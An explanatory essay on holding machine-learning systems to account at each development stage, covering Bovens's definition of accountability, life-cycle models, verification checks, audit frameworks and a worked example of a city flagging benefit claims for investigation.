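# Accountability for Machine-Learning Systems at Each Stage of Development, and How Far It Can Be Checked

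## What accountability means and how software development is divided into stages

Machine-learning systems are computer programs that get their behaviour from data. Engineers supply examples and a procedure that finds patterns in them, rather than writing out every rule. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and companies use them to run chatbots. When one of these systems does harm, somebody has to explain why it behaved as it did, and the explanation often lies in choices that several people made months or years earlier.

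Software engineers have long divided development into stages: planning, analysis, design, implementation, testing and maintenance. Several authors and laws now use these stages to organise accountability for machine learning, calling for a specification or a record at each stage and a named owner who answers for it. The underlying worry dates back at least to 1996, when Helen Nissenbaum warned that society was losing accountability as it handed consequential functions to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to that warning.

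### Accountability as a relationship

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist, and need not be the actor's employer. The account is the explanation and records that the actor gives the forum.

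The definition requires an obligation, so a company that chooses for itself what to publish is not giving an account in this sense. It also requires a particular forum, which excludes a company that addresses the public at large. Scholars disagreed about the clause on consequences. Some thought that reporting and debate were enough, but Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. He still chose the mild phrase "may face consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. The consequences can also come from a third party, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

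Giving an account has three phases: information, discussion and consequences. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a learned model and a financial regulator is the forum. In the information phase, the bank hands over its test results and a description of its data. In the discussion phase, the regulator asks why the model rejects applicants from one district twice as often as those from other districts, and the bank has to reply. In the consequences phase, the regulator approves the model, demands changes or imposes a fine. The phases can differ in strength. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, a review of the literature on accountability for algorithms, points out that little information does not have to mean little discussion. A regulator could also receive extensive information and ask no questions about it.

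Under this definition, an actor answers for conduct after the fact. Accountability also influences conduct in advance, because people who expect questions adjust what they do. Records from the development stages matter for both purposes.

"Accountable" is also used more loosely, as a compliment. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism. He cites a survey of bills proposed to the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, in which 50 to 70 bills per two-year term had the word in their titles and most hardly used it again. People disagree about what accountable behaviour requires, so the virtue is hard to test for. It is easier to check whether a mechanism exists, that is, whether some forum can question the bank and act on the answer.

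### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Three neighbouring words often stand in for accountability, and the bank shows how they come apart.

Transparency means that others can see how something works. If the bank publishes its model's code, anyone may inspect it, but nobody has to, and the bank doesn't have to respond to those who do. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite for accountability but not as enough for it, because openness need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. Wieringa adds that seeing how a system works doesn't show why somebody judged it good enough to use.

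Responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. An engineer who knowingly deletes a third of the defaulted loans from the data is to blame for the bad scores that result, even if no regulator ever asks about them. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) explains that records make an account possible, and the forum then uses the account to decide who was responsible. The forum may find no single culprit, as happened with the first Ariane 5 rocket. It destroyed itself soon after launch in June 1996, when a software routine failed while converting a number to a format too small to hold it. The inquiry board spread responsibility across several functions in the programme. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers could each have exposed the fault, but none did. No individual took the blame, though Kroll notes that the European Space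 Agency was certainly responsible as an organisation, and engineering practice changed significantly afterwards.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A court might order the bank to compensate an applicant whom it wrongly turned down. Liability can exist with very little accountability, because some liability rules apply whether or not anyone was at fault, and a bank that settles out of court may pay without explaining anything. There can also be accountability with little liability, since software vendors often disclaim liability, according to Kroll, and liability is difficult to establish under product-safety law.

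### The six stages

Textbooks divide the software life cycle differently and use different names for the stages. The table below has six stages and follows the descriptions in Wieringa, who uses them to organize what an account of an algorithm should contain. The last two columns give the decision made at each stage and what it might look like at the bank.

| Stage | Work | Decision it settles | At the bank |
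| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Stating users' needs and a strategy for development | Whether to build the system, and what for | Should software score applicants at all? |
| Analysis | Turning goals into functions and finding obstacles | What the system must do | Predict default within two years, using only permitted data |
| Design | Laying out the architecture | How the parts fit together | Which inputs, which kind of model, when a loan officer steps in |
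| Implementation | Programming the parts | How each part works in detail | The code that prepares the data and trains the model |
| Testing | Joining the parts and looking for errors | Whether the whole is fit for release | Is the error rate low enough, and for whom? |
| Maintenance | Running, repairing and re-evaluating the system | What to change, and when to stop | Retrain after a recession, or withdraw the model? |

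The idea of fixed stages grew out of problems with how early programmers worked. They mostly wrote some code and then fixed the problems in it, which Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, calls the code-and-fix model. After enough fixes, the code was so badly structured that every further repair was expensive, and even well-made software was often not what its users wanted. By 1956, the engineers of SAGE, a large American air-defence system, had a model with successive stages, from an operational plan to an evaluation of the system.

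The best-known version comes from Royce's 1970 paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, which presents a descending sequence: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Engineers now call this the waterfall model. Royce wrote that the plain sequence "is risky and invites failure", although many cite his paper as the founding argument for it. Teams don't find out how the program behaves, including its timing and use of storage, until testing, which comes near the end. If the program doesn't stay within its limits, they may have to reopen the design or even the requirements, and Royce expected overruns of up to 100 per cent in schedule or cost. He still thought the approach was sound if teams added five things: a preliminary design before analysis, thorough documentation, a pilot version built first, carefully planned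 testing and formal involvement of the customer.

His argument for documentation is already partly about accountability. A designer who reports only in speech can claim for months to be 90 per cent finished, but a written description forces him to take a definite position. When something goes wrong in operation, people blame the software first, so the documents have to be clear enough either to absolve it or "to fix the blame".

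Later engineers bent this sequence into a V, with coding at the bottom, and called it the V-model. The left arm runs down from requirements to the design of single modules, and the right arm runs up through the tests, with each test opposite the design stage it checks. Unit tests check the design of single modules, integration tests check the architecture that joins them, and system tests check the design of the whole. In acceptance tests, users compare the finished product with the requirements they agreed to. Engineers write each test plan during the matching design stage, before there is any code to run it on. When a test fails, this pairing helps a forum decide whom to question first. After an integration failure, for example, it can start by questioning the people who decided on the architecture.

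Real projects seldom went through the waterfall stages only once. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (Larman and Basili, 2003) describes decades of projects that built software in repeated short rounds. Programmers on NASA's Project Mercury in the early 1960s worked in half-day rounds and wrote tests before each small addition. The team behind the space shuttle's main flight software went through 17 rounds in 31 months between 1977 and 1980, because the requirements kept changing while they worked. Boehm turned the practice into a general scheme, the spiral model. In each cycle, developers first set out objectives, alternatives and constraints. They then address the largest remaining risks, build the next version or part of the product, and end with a review at which the people concerned commit to the next cycle.

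Boehm's criticism of the waterfall model is directly relevant to any plan to require a document at every stage. He wrote that finished documents worked well as a test of progress for compilers and secure operating systems, where engineers could say early on what they needed. For interactive programs, the same requirement led teams to write elaborate specifications of things they barely understood, and then large quantities of unusable code. David Parnas and Paul Clements reached a related conclusion in a 1986 paper subtitled "How and Why to Fake It". Larman and Basili report that the two believed in the ideal of complete specifications before development but thought it impractical, partly because users seldom know exactly what they want.

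The stages are still useful for accountability, but they are better understood as kinds of decision than as periods of time. A team may decide on a system's purpose, test a prototype, and then decide on the purpose again. Each time, a forum can ask who made the decision and why. It should also be a little suspicious of records that show the stages in perfect order, since few projects run that way.

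### How a learned system differs from a written program

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. A programmer at a bank might write an instruction to reject any applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. A colleague can read that line, object to it and find out who added it.

Engineers building a learned system make three main choices. They choose the data, say 200,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. They choose an architecture, which is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. And they choose an objective, which measures how wrong the formula's predictions are. If *x* stands for the facts in one application, *y* for what happened (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and *w* for all the parameters, then the formula's prediction is *f(x, w)*, and a simple objective is the average of (*f(x, w)* − *y*)² over all the loans.

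Training is the search for values of *w* that make this average small. The parameters usually start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. If the formula gives a 0.1 chance of default to an applicant who defaulted, the squared error is 0.81. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The rule for judging applicants is the formula with its final values. Nobody wrote this rule by hand, and in a large model it is spread over millions or billions of numbers, none of which means much on its own. The same code trained on another bank's loans would produce a different rule.

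Engineers use this method when they cannot write the rule themselves. Kroll gives the example of recognising objects in images, which researchers tried for decades to capture in explicit definitions. The drawback, he says, is that a rule left to the system does not get even the basic scrutiny, verification and validation that rules get when engineers and policymakers construct them with care. That puts it strongly, since engineers can still test the trained model on new cases, but nobody reads the rule and approves it. People can still answer for the decisions made before and after training, about what goes into it and whether the result is good enough to use.

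### Validation, verification and three checks

A specification states in advance what a system must do or how a team must carry out a stage. For example, a specification of behaviour could say that a lending model must reject no more than 5 per cent of applicants who would have repaid. A specification of work could say that the team must test the model on loans that were not used to train it.

Validation means checking whether a specification calls for the right thing, and verification means checking whether the system or the work meets it. Easterbrook (2004), in lecture slides for software engineers, puts the two questions as "Are we building the right system?" and "Are we building the system right?" Some engineering definitions make the distinction less clear by using "validation" for the final test of finished software against its requirements. Easterbrook's sense is more useful to a forum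 because it allows the forum to conclude that a system met its requirements but the requirements were wrong.

Ariane 5 had a fault of that kind. The routine that crashed kept the rocket balanced on the ground and served no purpose after liftoff. The designers had kept it running in case the launch was briefly delayed, and the inquiry board found that nobody had fully analysed or understood that decision. A tester who took the decision as given would have had no reason to question it.

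Verification of a learned system divides into three checks, which need different evidence:

- The behavioural check asks whether the system's outputs meet the specification.
- The identity check asks whether the system in use is the one that the team documented and tested.
- The process check asks whether the team carried out the recorded development steps as described.

Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a system would pass the others. The bank's model may do well in every behavioural test while its servers run a newer, untested version. Even if the servers run exactly the tested version, that version may turn away one good applicant in five. Training can also produce a bad rule from data that the team collected and documented just as the plan required. Mistakes in development can even make the results look better. If an engineer let the test loans slip into the training data,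 the model has been trained on the answers, and its excellent score shows little about how it will treat the next applicant.

Even a system that passes all three can do harm if validation failed. Suppose the bank specified only that the model must keep defaults low. A model that rejects nearly every applicant would meet that specification, the bank's servers could run the tested version, and every entry in the development record could be true.

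## The case for giving an account at each stage

If a bank specifies only that its lending model must keep defaults low, it makes its mistake during analysis, before anyone has written code. A regulator who examines the finished model can find that it rejects too many good applicants, but can't tell from the model who chose that target, what else they considered or whether anyone objected. People who call for an account at each stage want the regulator to be able to get answers about such choices that don't depend on somebody's memory.

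### Wieringa's review

Wieringa collected 242 English-language articles published from 2008 to 2018 and treated 93 of them as the core literature on algorithmic accountability. She sorted them by five elements of Bovens's definition of accountability: the actor, the forum, the relationship between the two, the content of the account, and the consequences. Few of the articles made much use of accountability theory.

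They also disagreed about when an actor should give its account. Wieringa favours scrutiny throughout and groups the six life-cycle stages into three periods for giving accounts: before the work (planning and analysis), during it (design, implementation and testing) and after it (maintenance).

Before the fact, Wieringa asks who, what, where, when and why, and whom the system will affect. The bank would have to say whose values went into the system, which alternatives it rejected, and when it will check whether it still needs the system. During the work, most of the questions begin with "how", such as how the team tested the model and what it changed as a result, how it keeps race from entering through a stand-in such as a postcode, and how free a loan officer is to overrule the score. After the fact, the bank has to show whether the system still meets its original specification and what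 it can tell a rejected applicant. Wieringa doesn't mean these questions as a checklist. Examining every algorithm rigorously would cost too much, so she suggests starting with systems that substantially affect individuals.

She therefore defines algorithmic accountability as concerning "a networked account for a socio-technical algorithmic system", one that follows the stages of the system's life. The account is "networked" because those who decide to have the system, those who develop it and those who use it each owe part of it. "Socio-technical" means that the system includes the people and procedures around the code. Each actor answers for its own decisions to forums inside or outside the organisation. A forum can ask for a modular account, which covers one part of the system, or an integral account of the whole.

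Other researchers have taken up similar ideas. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) applies the same three periods to datasets, and *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) treats development as only a fraction of the life cycle that matters. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) attributes to Wieringa the conclusion that organisations must establish accountability separately for each phase, but she also allows for an integral account. A literature review can show that many scholars want such accounts, but it is weak evidence that the accounts lead to better systems or fairer judgements, which Wieringa did not test.

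### Reasons and the decisions behind them

Wieringa doesn't lay out her argument step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A forum needs the reasons behind a system as well as its mechanism.
2. Those reasons lie in decisions that people made.
3. The decisions fall at identifiable points, and each has an owner.
4. Records made at the time are better evidence than later reconstruction.

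None of them holds without qualification.

*Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) discusses a fatal accident in Arizona that shows how a mechanism differs from a reason. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit a pedestrian. Its software had misdetected her, and the distracted safety driver did not brake in time. The chassis manufacturer had fitted an emergency brake, but someone had disabled it because it interfered with the self-driving functions. A forum that knows all this will still want to ask who thought the car was fit for the road with that brake off, and what they expected to take its place. Wieringa extends her point about transparency to explainable AI, the research on making models intelligible. Researchers may explain a whole model or a single output, inspect a model's inner workings, or build a readable model from the start, but none of this justifies the system.

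When English courts review the decisions of public bodies, they mostly ask whether the official followed a proper process. They check whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided any appearance of bias, and did not simply hand the decision to somebody else. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) points out that this body of law contains no general duty to give reasons, although it applies even to decisions about life and death. The paper argues that a court could review a learned system in the same way, by examining how the designers selected the factors and the training data, and what information went into a particular decision, without having to understand the model's workings.

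So a forum can sometimes do without stated reasons, but it still needs evidence of how people decided, or what *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes as insight into the actor's actions. This weaker premise is enough for the argument.

Nobody wrote the rule in a learned model, so it is less obvious that the reasons for its behavior lie in people's decisions. Engineers have trouble tracing the behavior back to those decisions. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 19 people about the systems cars use to detect their surroundings, and seven of them brought up traceability. Interviewees said that when a module misses its performance target, the source of the problem is hard to find because learned models and ordinary code work together. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) repeat a related warning from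 other engineers that a learned model mixes its sources of data, so changing any one thing affects everything else.

Stage accounts are better at showing whether a decision was defensible than at showing which decision caused a given error. Suppose a bank's analysts trained a lending model on loans from boom years. A regulator may never establish whether that choice led to the rejection of a particular applicant, but it can still ask why the analysts thought those years were a fair guide to the present, and judge their answer by what they knew at the time.

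### Whether each decision has a time and an owner

Wieringa concedes that the boundaries between stages are artificial, partly because teams return to earlier stages. Teams also decide some parts of the after-the-fact account, such as what to disclose, long before maintenance begins. She cites Neyland, who helped design a surveillance system that was meant to be ethical and studied how its makers accounted for it. Project members and an ethics board passed questions back and forth between meetings and carried some into later projects, so no single person or moment settled how to account for the system.

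Giving an account at each stage is manageable if the team updates the record when it makes a decision rather than on a fixed schedule. Wieringa asks how, why and by how much the system changed over time, and whether the changes mean the team should reopen earlier questions.

This answer is harder to apply to machine learning, because so much of the work is trial and error. A team may train fifty versions of a model in a week and keep the one with the best score, and it isn't clear which of those steps counts as a decision. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that fast, iterative AI development is hard for auditors, who are used to the heavier documentation of industries such as aerospace and medicine.

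*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) divides the life cycle into formalisation (stating the problem), data management, model management and deployment, and lets a team repeat the work within each phase as often as it needs to. The team must specify before it implements and "document while making". Each phase has owners and expected documents, and at each critical phase someone has to justify going ahead or stopping. The fifty versions can then be entries in a log, and whoever approves one has to explain the choice. The researchers tried their audit procedure in two pilots, both at members of their own consortium. The pilots are some evidence that organisations can work this way, but little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

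A newer objection is that owners may not be able to understand what they approve. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now write code that a person only approves. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that the person who approves a change can also understand it as long as decisions arrive no faster than that person can properly check them. Once decisions arrive faster than a certain multiple of that checking rate, which depends on the work and the reviewer, the person has too little time to understand each one, and approval becomes a formality.

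Suppose agents send a reviewer 200 code changes in an eight-hour day. She has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the log will show her name beside all 200 whether or not she studied them. Romanchuk and Bondar call it a responsibility vacuum when a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. They expect more automated tests to worsen the problem, because a busy reviewer will look at the test results instead of the code.

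This argument rests on assumptions rather than data, and one of them is that nobody owns anything larger than a single change. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves suggest that organisations make someone answer for a batch of changes or for a whole system. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) similarly argues that somebody still has to create the policies, set the risk thresholds and change the rules, and that organisations should make that responsibility explicit. Stage-based accounts fit this arrangement quite well, since a stage is much larger than a change. But they are less detailed, because the owner of the implementation stage can explain the rule that let 200 changes through but probably can't explain a particular change among them.

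### Records made at the time

People forget why they did things, and after a failure they have a motive to misremember in their own favor. Auditors take this into account. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, notes that auditing standards treat people's answers to questions as weak evidence, which an auditor should combine with inspecting documents or repeating the work. The same standards treat undocumented work as not done.

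When teams don't give an account at each stage, auditors often find that documents are missing or scattered among teams, according to Raji and colleagues. The auditors then make the product team write the documents afterwards, or write them themselves. Such a document may describe the model accurately, but it is poor evidence of what the team considered before choosing that model.

Records made at the time have problems too, since the people who make them know that someone may read them. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 practitioners in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and 16 reported faults in their organisation's records, such as missing details. One respondent described people who changed information en masse to meet their performance targets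 and changed it back after the audit. But 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was for the better. These are self-reports from an online panel, mostly from people with no more than five years in their roles, and they don't show how many records were false.

Later reconstruction has the same problems. An employee who would falsify a log in March would presumably also give a false account in December, when he knows exactly what the forum suspects. A record made at the time is therefore still more reliable than a later reconstruction, and the case for this is much stronger if nobody could have altered the record since then without leaving a trace.

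### The value of an early account

Some authors in Wieringa's review hold that only accounts given after the fact are meaningful. Organisations that analyse large collections of data keep looking for new ways to use the data, so an account written in advance may describe a use that never happens and omit the one that does. Neyland warns that an advance account can also attribute too much certainty about the future to an algorithm.

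Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) gives anticipatory accountability, during design and development, priority over remedial accountability, which consists of corrections and justifications afterwards. Leslie calls the remedial kind a necessary fallback, though no less important. One reason to agree is that an account given afterwards can come too late for the people affected. Raji and colleagues observe that outside audits usually take place after release, when a system has already affected its users.

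An advance account can state the team's intentions and assumptions rather than make a forecast, which also weakens the objection. If the bank records during planning its assumption that unemployment will stay below 6 per cent, a later forum can check whether that is still true. Wieringa wants regular evaluations to test such assumptions and to check whether the system works and is still needed. The objection does hold for new uses, however. When a company uses old data for a new purpose, its early account no longer covers what it is doing, so it owes another one.

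### Systems built by several firms

Many systems never pass through six stages in one organisation. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, which let respondents choose more than one answer, 65 per cent said that in-house staff had helped design their systems, 41 per cent named contractors or consultants, 32 per cent firms hired to build a custom system, and 30 per cent commercial products made for many purposes. Wieringa's list of risks to accountability includes the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute that it is hard to say who should answer.

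A system built on a general-purpose model, such as a bank's chatbot that runs on a language model, involves at least two life cycles. The developer plans, trains and tests the model with no particular bank in mind. The bank then plans a chatbot, designs it around the model, and tests and maintains the result. The bank can't explain most of what happened before it bought access to the model. Even with simpler systems, a supplier's secrecy can prevent people from finding out how a system works. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because it belonged to a third party and contained protected intellectual property.

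They reply by treating procurement as a step with its own records. The buyer should keep the contract, the tender documents, the specifications and any checks it made on the supplier. It should also secure a right to audit the supplier or compel it to provide information. A bank can probably get such terms from a contractor who builds one system to order, but it has less leverage over a developer with thousands of customers. Azarang cites *Silent Updates*, a study of nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models. None published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in service was the one in the documentation.

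A bank in this position can still account for its own decisions, including its decision to rely on a supplier whose records it hasn't seen. Accountability for the earlier stages requires a forum with direct power over the developer.

### Three related schemes

Other authors divide the work differently and have different forums in mind. Raji and colleagues propose an internal audit, and Cobbe and colleagues propose a framework they call reviewability. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets out a principle of traceability.

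| Scheme | What it divides | Forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wieringa | The life of a system: six stages in three periods | Any of several, for one part or for the whole |
| Raji and colleagues | An audit: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing, reflection | The company's own auditors and leadership |
| Cobbe and colleagues | A decision-making process: commissioning, model building, decision-making, investigation | Regulators, courts, people subject to decisions, the organisation itself |
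| *Outlining Traceability* | No stages; it links records of behaviour, construction and purpose | Left open |

Raji and colleagues propose that a separate team inside the company audit a system before launch, while the product team is still working on it. They illustrate this with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one wanting a tool for screening cases of possible child abuse and the other a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. During scoping, the auditors review each system's purpose and likely social effects. During mapping, they identify and interview the people involved and begin a list of ways the system could fail, a technique from safety engineering. They then collect the product team's documents ("artifacts") and test the system, giving priority to the most serious risks on the list. During reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles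 and draw up a plan for repairs.

All the documents go into a design history file so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. The idea comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers have to keep such a file. In the example, the smile detector works less well for some people, including those with autism. The company could retrain it on more varied faces before release, or cancel the screening tool altogether.

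Internal auditors can examine training data and intermediate models, which companies often protect from outsiders as trade secrets. But, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, these auditors share an interest with the organisation they are auditing. Benbouzid and colleagues object that the scheme is designed for internal audits and a particular phase of the life cycle. They want a procedure that outside auditors can also use, at any phase. The company's leadership is a forum by Bovens's definition, because it can question the product team and stop the project. But this arrangement alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer to the families whom the screening tool would affect. Raji and colleagues think internal audits complement outside scrutiny, partly because outside auditors could use the documents that internal audits produce.

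Reviewability covers more of a system's life, from the first idea for it to later investigations of its effects. It also covers single decisions, such as the rejection of one applicant. Cobbe and colleagues criticise earlier schemes, including Wieringa's, for concentrating on the model and missing procurement, impact assessments, consequences and audits. This criticism is a little unfair to Wieringa, who discusses impact assessments and outside suppliers at some length, but she has no separate stage for investigation.

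Cobbe and colleagues also worry about the quantity of records. Developers may leave something out because they didn't realise it would matter, and an incomplete record can lead a forum to look for the fault in the wrong place. Recording everything can bury the important parts and raises concerns about surveillance. They therefore want records to be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to their readers. This advice is sensible but hard to follow in advance, because a court deciding on liability needs different material from a rejected applicant, and a development team can only guess which of them will ask for the records.

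In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll describes traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. He drew up requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the available tools, and found gaps. At the bank, a regulator could start from a rejected application and follow links to the version of the model that scored it, the data and tests behind that version, and the person who set the target. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) objects that this principle gives designers no structured framework to use during development, and builds on reviewability instead. The two ideas are compatible, because a team can use a list of stages to decide when to record something, and a forum can later follow the links from a harm back to that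 record.

Azarang has a different reservation, which is that traceability shows how records relate to one another but not whether the evidence at the time justified going ahead. Someone has to judge that, and must be able to conclude that it didn't. Even if every link from the rejected application back to the bank's target is intact, the target could be indefensible.

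## What each stage should specify and record

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, by Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google, has the most detailed plan for recording targets, and the reasons for them, at every stage. It proposes five documents, each with designated owners: a requirements specification, a design document, an implementation diary, a testing report and a maintenance plan. The paper focuses on datasets because engineers tend to take data for granted once it exists, but the plan needs few changes to cover a whole system.

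Suppose a city receives 20,000 benefit claims a year and has enough investigators to examine 1,000 of them. It wants a model that ranks the claims by how likely they are to contain an error and flags the top 1,000 for investigation. About 19,000 of the claims are correct. The city requires that the model flag at most 4 per cent of these, and that this rate differ by at most 1 percentage point between claims made in the city's main language and claims made in other languages.

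Four per cent of 19,000 is 760, so the city accepts that it may investigate 760 people a year whose claims were correct. If 760 of the 1,000 flags are wrong, investigators find only 240 of the 1,000 incorrect claims. Choosing 1,000 claims at random would wrongly flag about 950 people, or 5 per cent, so a model can meet the limit by doing only somewhat better than chance. The city can debate whether that is good enough much more easily before it has paid for a model.

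### Planning

Hutchinson and colleagues have no separate planning stage and instead begin their requirements specification with the question of whether data is the right answer to the problem. For a whole system, a separate planning document is probably better, because the person entitled to decide whether a city should score its claimants is rarely the person who writes technical requirements. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) also starts with a separate stage for setting objectives, in which an organisation states the system's scope, purpose and ethical boundaries, and assigns ownership of decisions and oversight. The framework is a proposal, so it is weak evidence that the extra stage helps.

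The city's planning statement could fit on two pages. It would give the model's purpose, to help investigators spend their time well, and the alternatives the city considered, such as random checks or clearer claim forms. It would also name the people affected, set a date for reviewing whether the city still needs the model, and rule out some uses. The head of the benefits office would sign it.

A caseworker breaks this plan by stopping somebody's payments because of a high score, even if the model meets every technical requirement. The head of benefits breaks it by letting the review date pass without a decision.

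### Analysis

The analysis stage establishes what the system must do and why, and the design stage establishes how it will do it. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a function that is required to return a sorted list. Using bubble sort, one of several sorting methods, is a design decision, and choosing the data structures for it is part of implementation. In the city, the 4 per cent limit is a requirement, and the choice between a simple points system and a neural network is a design decision.

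Keeping the requirements document separate from the design document helps a forum. If the city had only a design document, an auditor who found 900 wrongful flags couldn't tell whether the team had missed its limit or never had one. Hutchinson and colleagues also warn that the people consulted may try to fit the requirements to an existing dataset instead of thinking through what they need.

*System Analysis for Responsible Design of Modern AI/ML Systems* (Goodwin and Caceres, 2022) applies a method from older kinds of engineering. The team sets tolerable rates of false alarms and missed detections while it is still defining the problem, and later tests the system against those rates. To set them, it considers the consequences of each kind of mistake for the operator and for the person the system wrongly picks out. Operators often think in terms of mistakes per hour or per day, which is useful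 for everyone else too. Over 250 working days, 760 wrongful flags a year come to about three a day.

A limit on false alarms usually needs to be paired with a second requirement, because a model that flagged nobody would meet the limit. The city avoids this problem by fixing the number of flags at 1,000, so a limit of 760 wrong flags guarantees at least 240 correct ones. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention a sepsis-detection model that many hospitals used even though it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis.

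The requirements specification holds all this. Hutchinson and colleagues' template has fields for intended and unintended uses, the people consulted and how the team resolved their conflicting needs, who must be represented in the data, and signatures and later changes. It also sets out roles for an owner, stakeholders and a reviewer. If an advice centre for claimants asked the city for a limit of 2 per cent, only 380 of the 1,000 flags could be wrongful and the other 620 would have to be right. The engineers might doubt that any model could find 62 per cent of the incorrect claims with so few flags. The specification should then contain the request, the doubt and the name of whoever settled on 4 per cent.

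An owner fails at this stage by leaving out a requirement, writing one that nobody can measure ("the model must be fair"), or changing one without logging it. For example, if somebody raised the limit to 5 per cent after seeing poor test results and didn't log the change, random selection could meet the city's requirement.

### Requirements written as tests

*Towards Accountability Driven Development for Machine Learning Systems* (Fung, Pang and colleagues, 2021) turns requirements into tests before anyone writes code. It adapts behaviour-driven development, in which programmers and users describe what software should do in short scenarios written in ordinary language. Every scenario has the same form: given a starting situation, when something happens, then the system must respond in a certain way.

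The team and the intended users first agree on requirements for accuracy, fairness, transparency and explanations. They write test scenarios for each requirement and run the tests. The first test must fail, since there is no system yet. Developers then build the system and improve it until it passes every scenario. Each pass has to produce information, such as an accuracy figure, that the team keeps for later investigations. If the participants can't agree on a scenario, they record the disagreement.

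Their example is a bank that uses a model to decide on mortgages. In one scenario, the bank has approved applicant A, and applicant B applies for the same amount with the same features but a different ethnicity. The bank should then approve B too. A second scenario applies the same rule to rejections. Two more scenarios require a report with every decision, listing the weight of each of the applicant's features.

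Lawyers and loan officers can read such scenarios and object to them, which is an advantage over a page of statistical measures. But the fairness scenarios detect only models that use ethnicity directly. Applicants A and B are given the same postcode, so a model that marks down everyone from a mostly minority district would pass. The city's requirement is about rates, so it needs a scenario with many claims: given 2,000 past claims whose correctness investigators have established, when the model flags the 100 with the highest scores, then it flags at most 4 per cent of the correct claims, and the rates for the two language groups differ by at most 1 percentage point. The mortgage scenarios all concern individual applicants, although the method also allows scenarios with many cases.

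Fung and colleagues also treat data collection, data preparation and model building as one component and test them together. This makes the scenarios simpler to write but loses some of the V-model's benefit, which is that a failed test points to a particular design stage. They left building an example model to future work, so they argue for the method but report no results from using it.

### Design

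The design document explains how the team will meet each requirement and why it chose that approach over others. For a dataset, the first question is whether a suitable one already exists, and the template has a table for comparing candidates. Subject experts advise the owner, and a reviewer checks the result. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend that owners think of the questions they would dread being asked and answer them in the document.

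The city's lead data scientist dreads being asked about her use of past investigations as training data. They are the obvious choice because investigators have already established which of those claims were wrong. But investigators chose those claims because they looked suspicious, so a model trained on them will partly learn whom investigators tend to suspect. She uses them anyway, because no other dataset is as large, and tests the model on 2,000 past claims drawn at random. Checking those claims would take the investigators two years, so the city has to hire temporary staff. The document should record the weakness in the training data, the remedy and its cost.

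She also bars the model from using a claimant's language as an input but requires the team to record it for every test claim. This would look odd without a written reason, which is that nobody could otherwise calculate the gap between the groups.

A design is inadequate if it doesn't address every requirement, or if it leaves out the reasons for a choice or the alternatives to it. If the design is sound, the team violates it by departing from it without telling anyone.

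### Implementation

Even a careful design leaves many small decisions to the people who carry it out. Hutchinson and colleagues want these recorded in an implementation diary, which they compare to programmers' comments in their code. Computer logs can often show what somebody did, so the diary is most useful for recording why they did it. A team can also use its task-tracking software to block each decision until somebody has justified it there. The implementation stage has its own owner, and the people who collect and label the data contribute entries to the diary.

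In the city, a data engineer notices that claims that arrived without all their supporting papers were more often wrong. She adds "papers missing" as an input and takes a minute to write a two-line explanation, which later proves important.

The team breaks the specification for this stage if it departs from the design without recording it in the diary, or fills in the diary all at once at the end. Checking whether the entries are true requires evidence from outside the diary.

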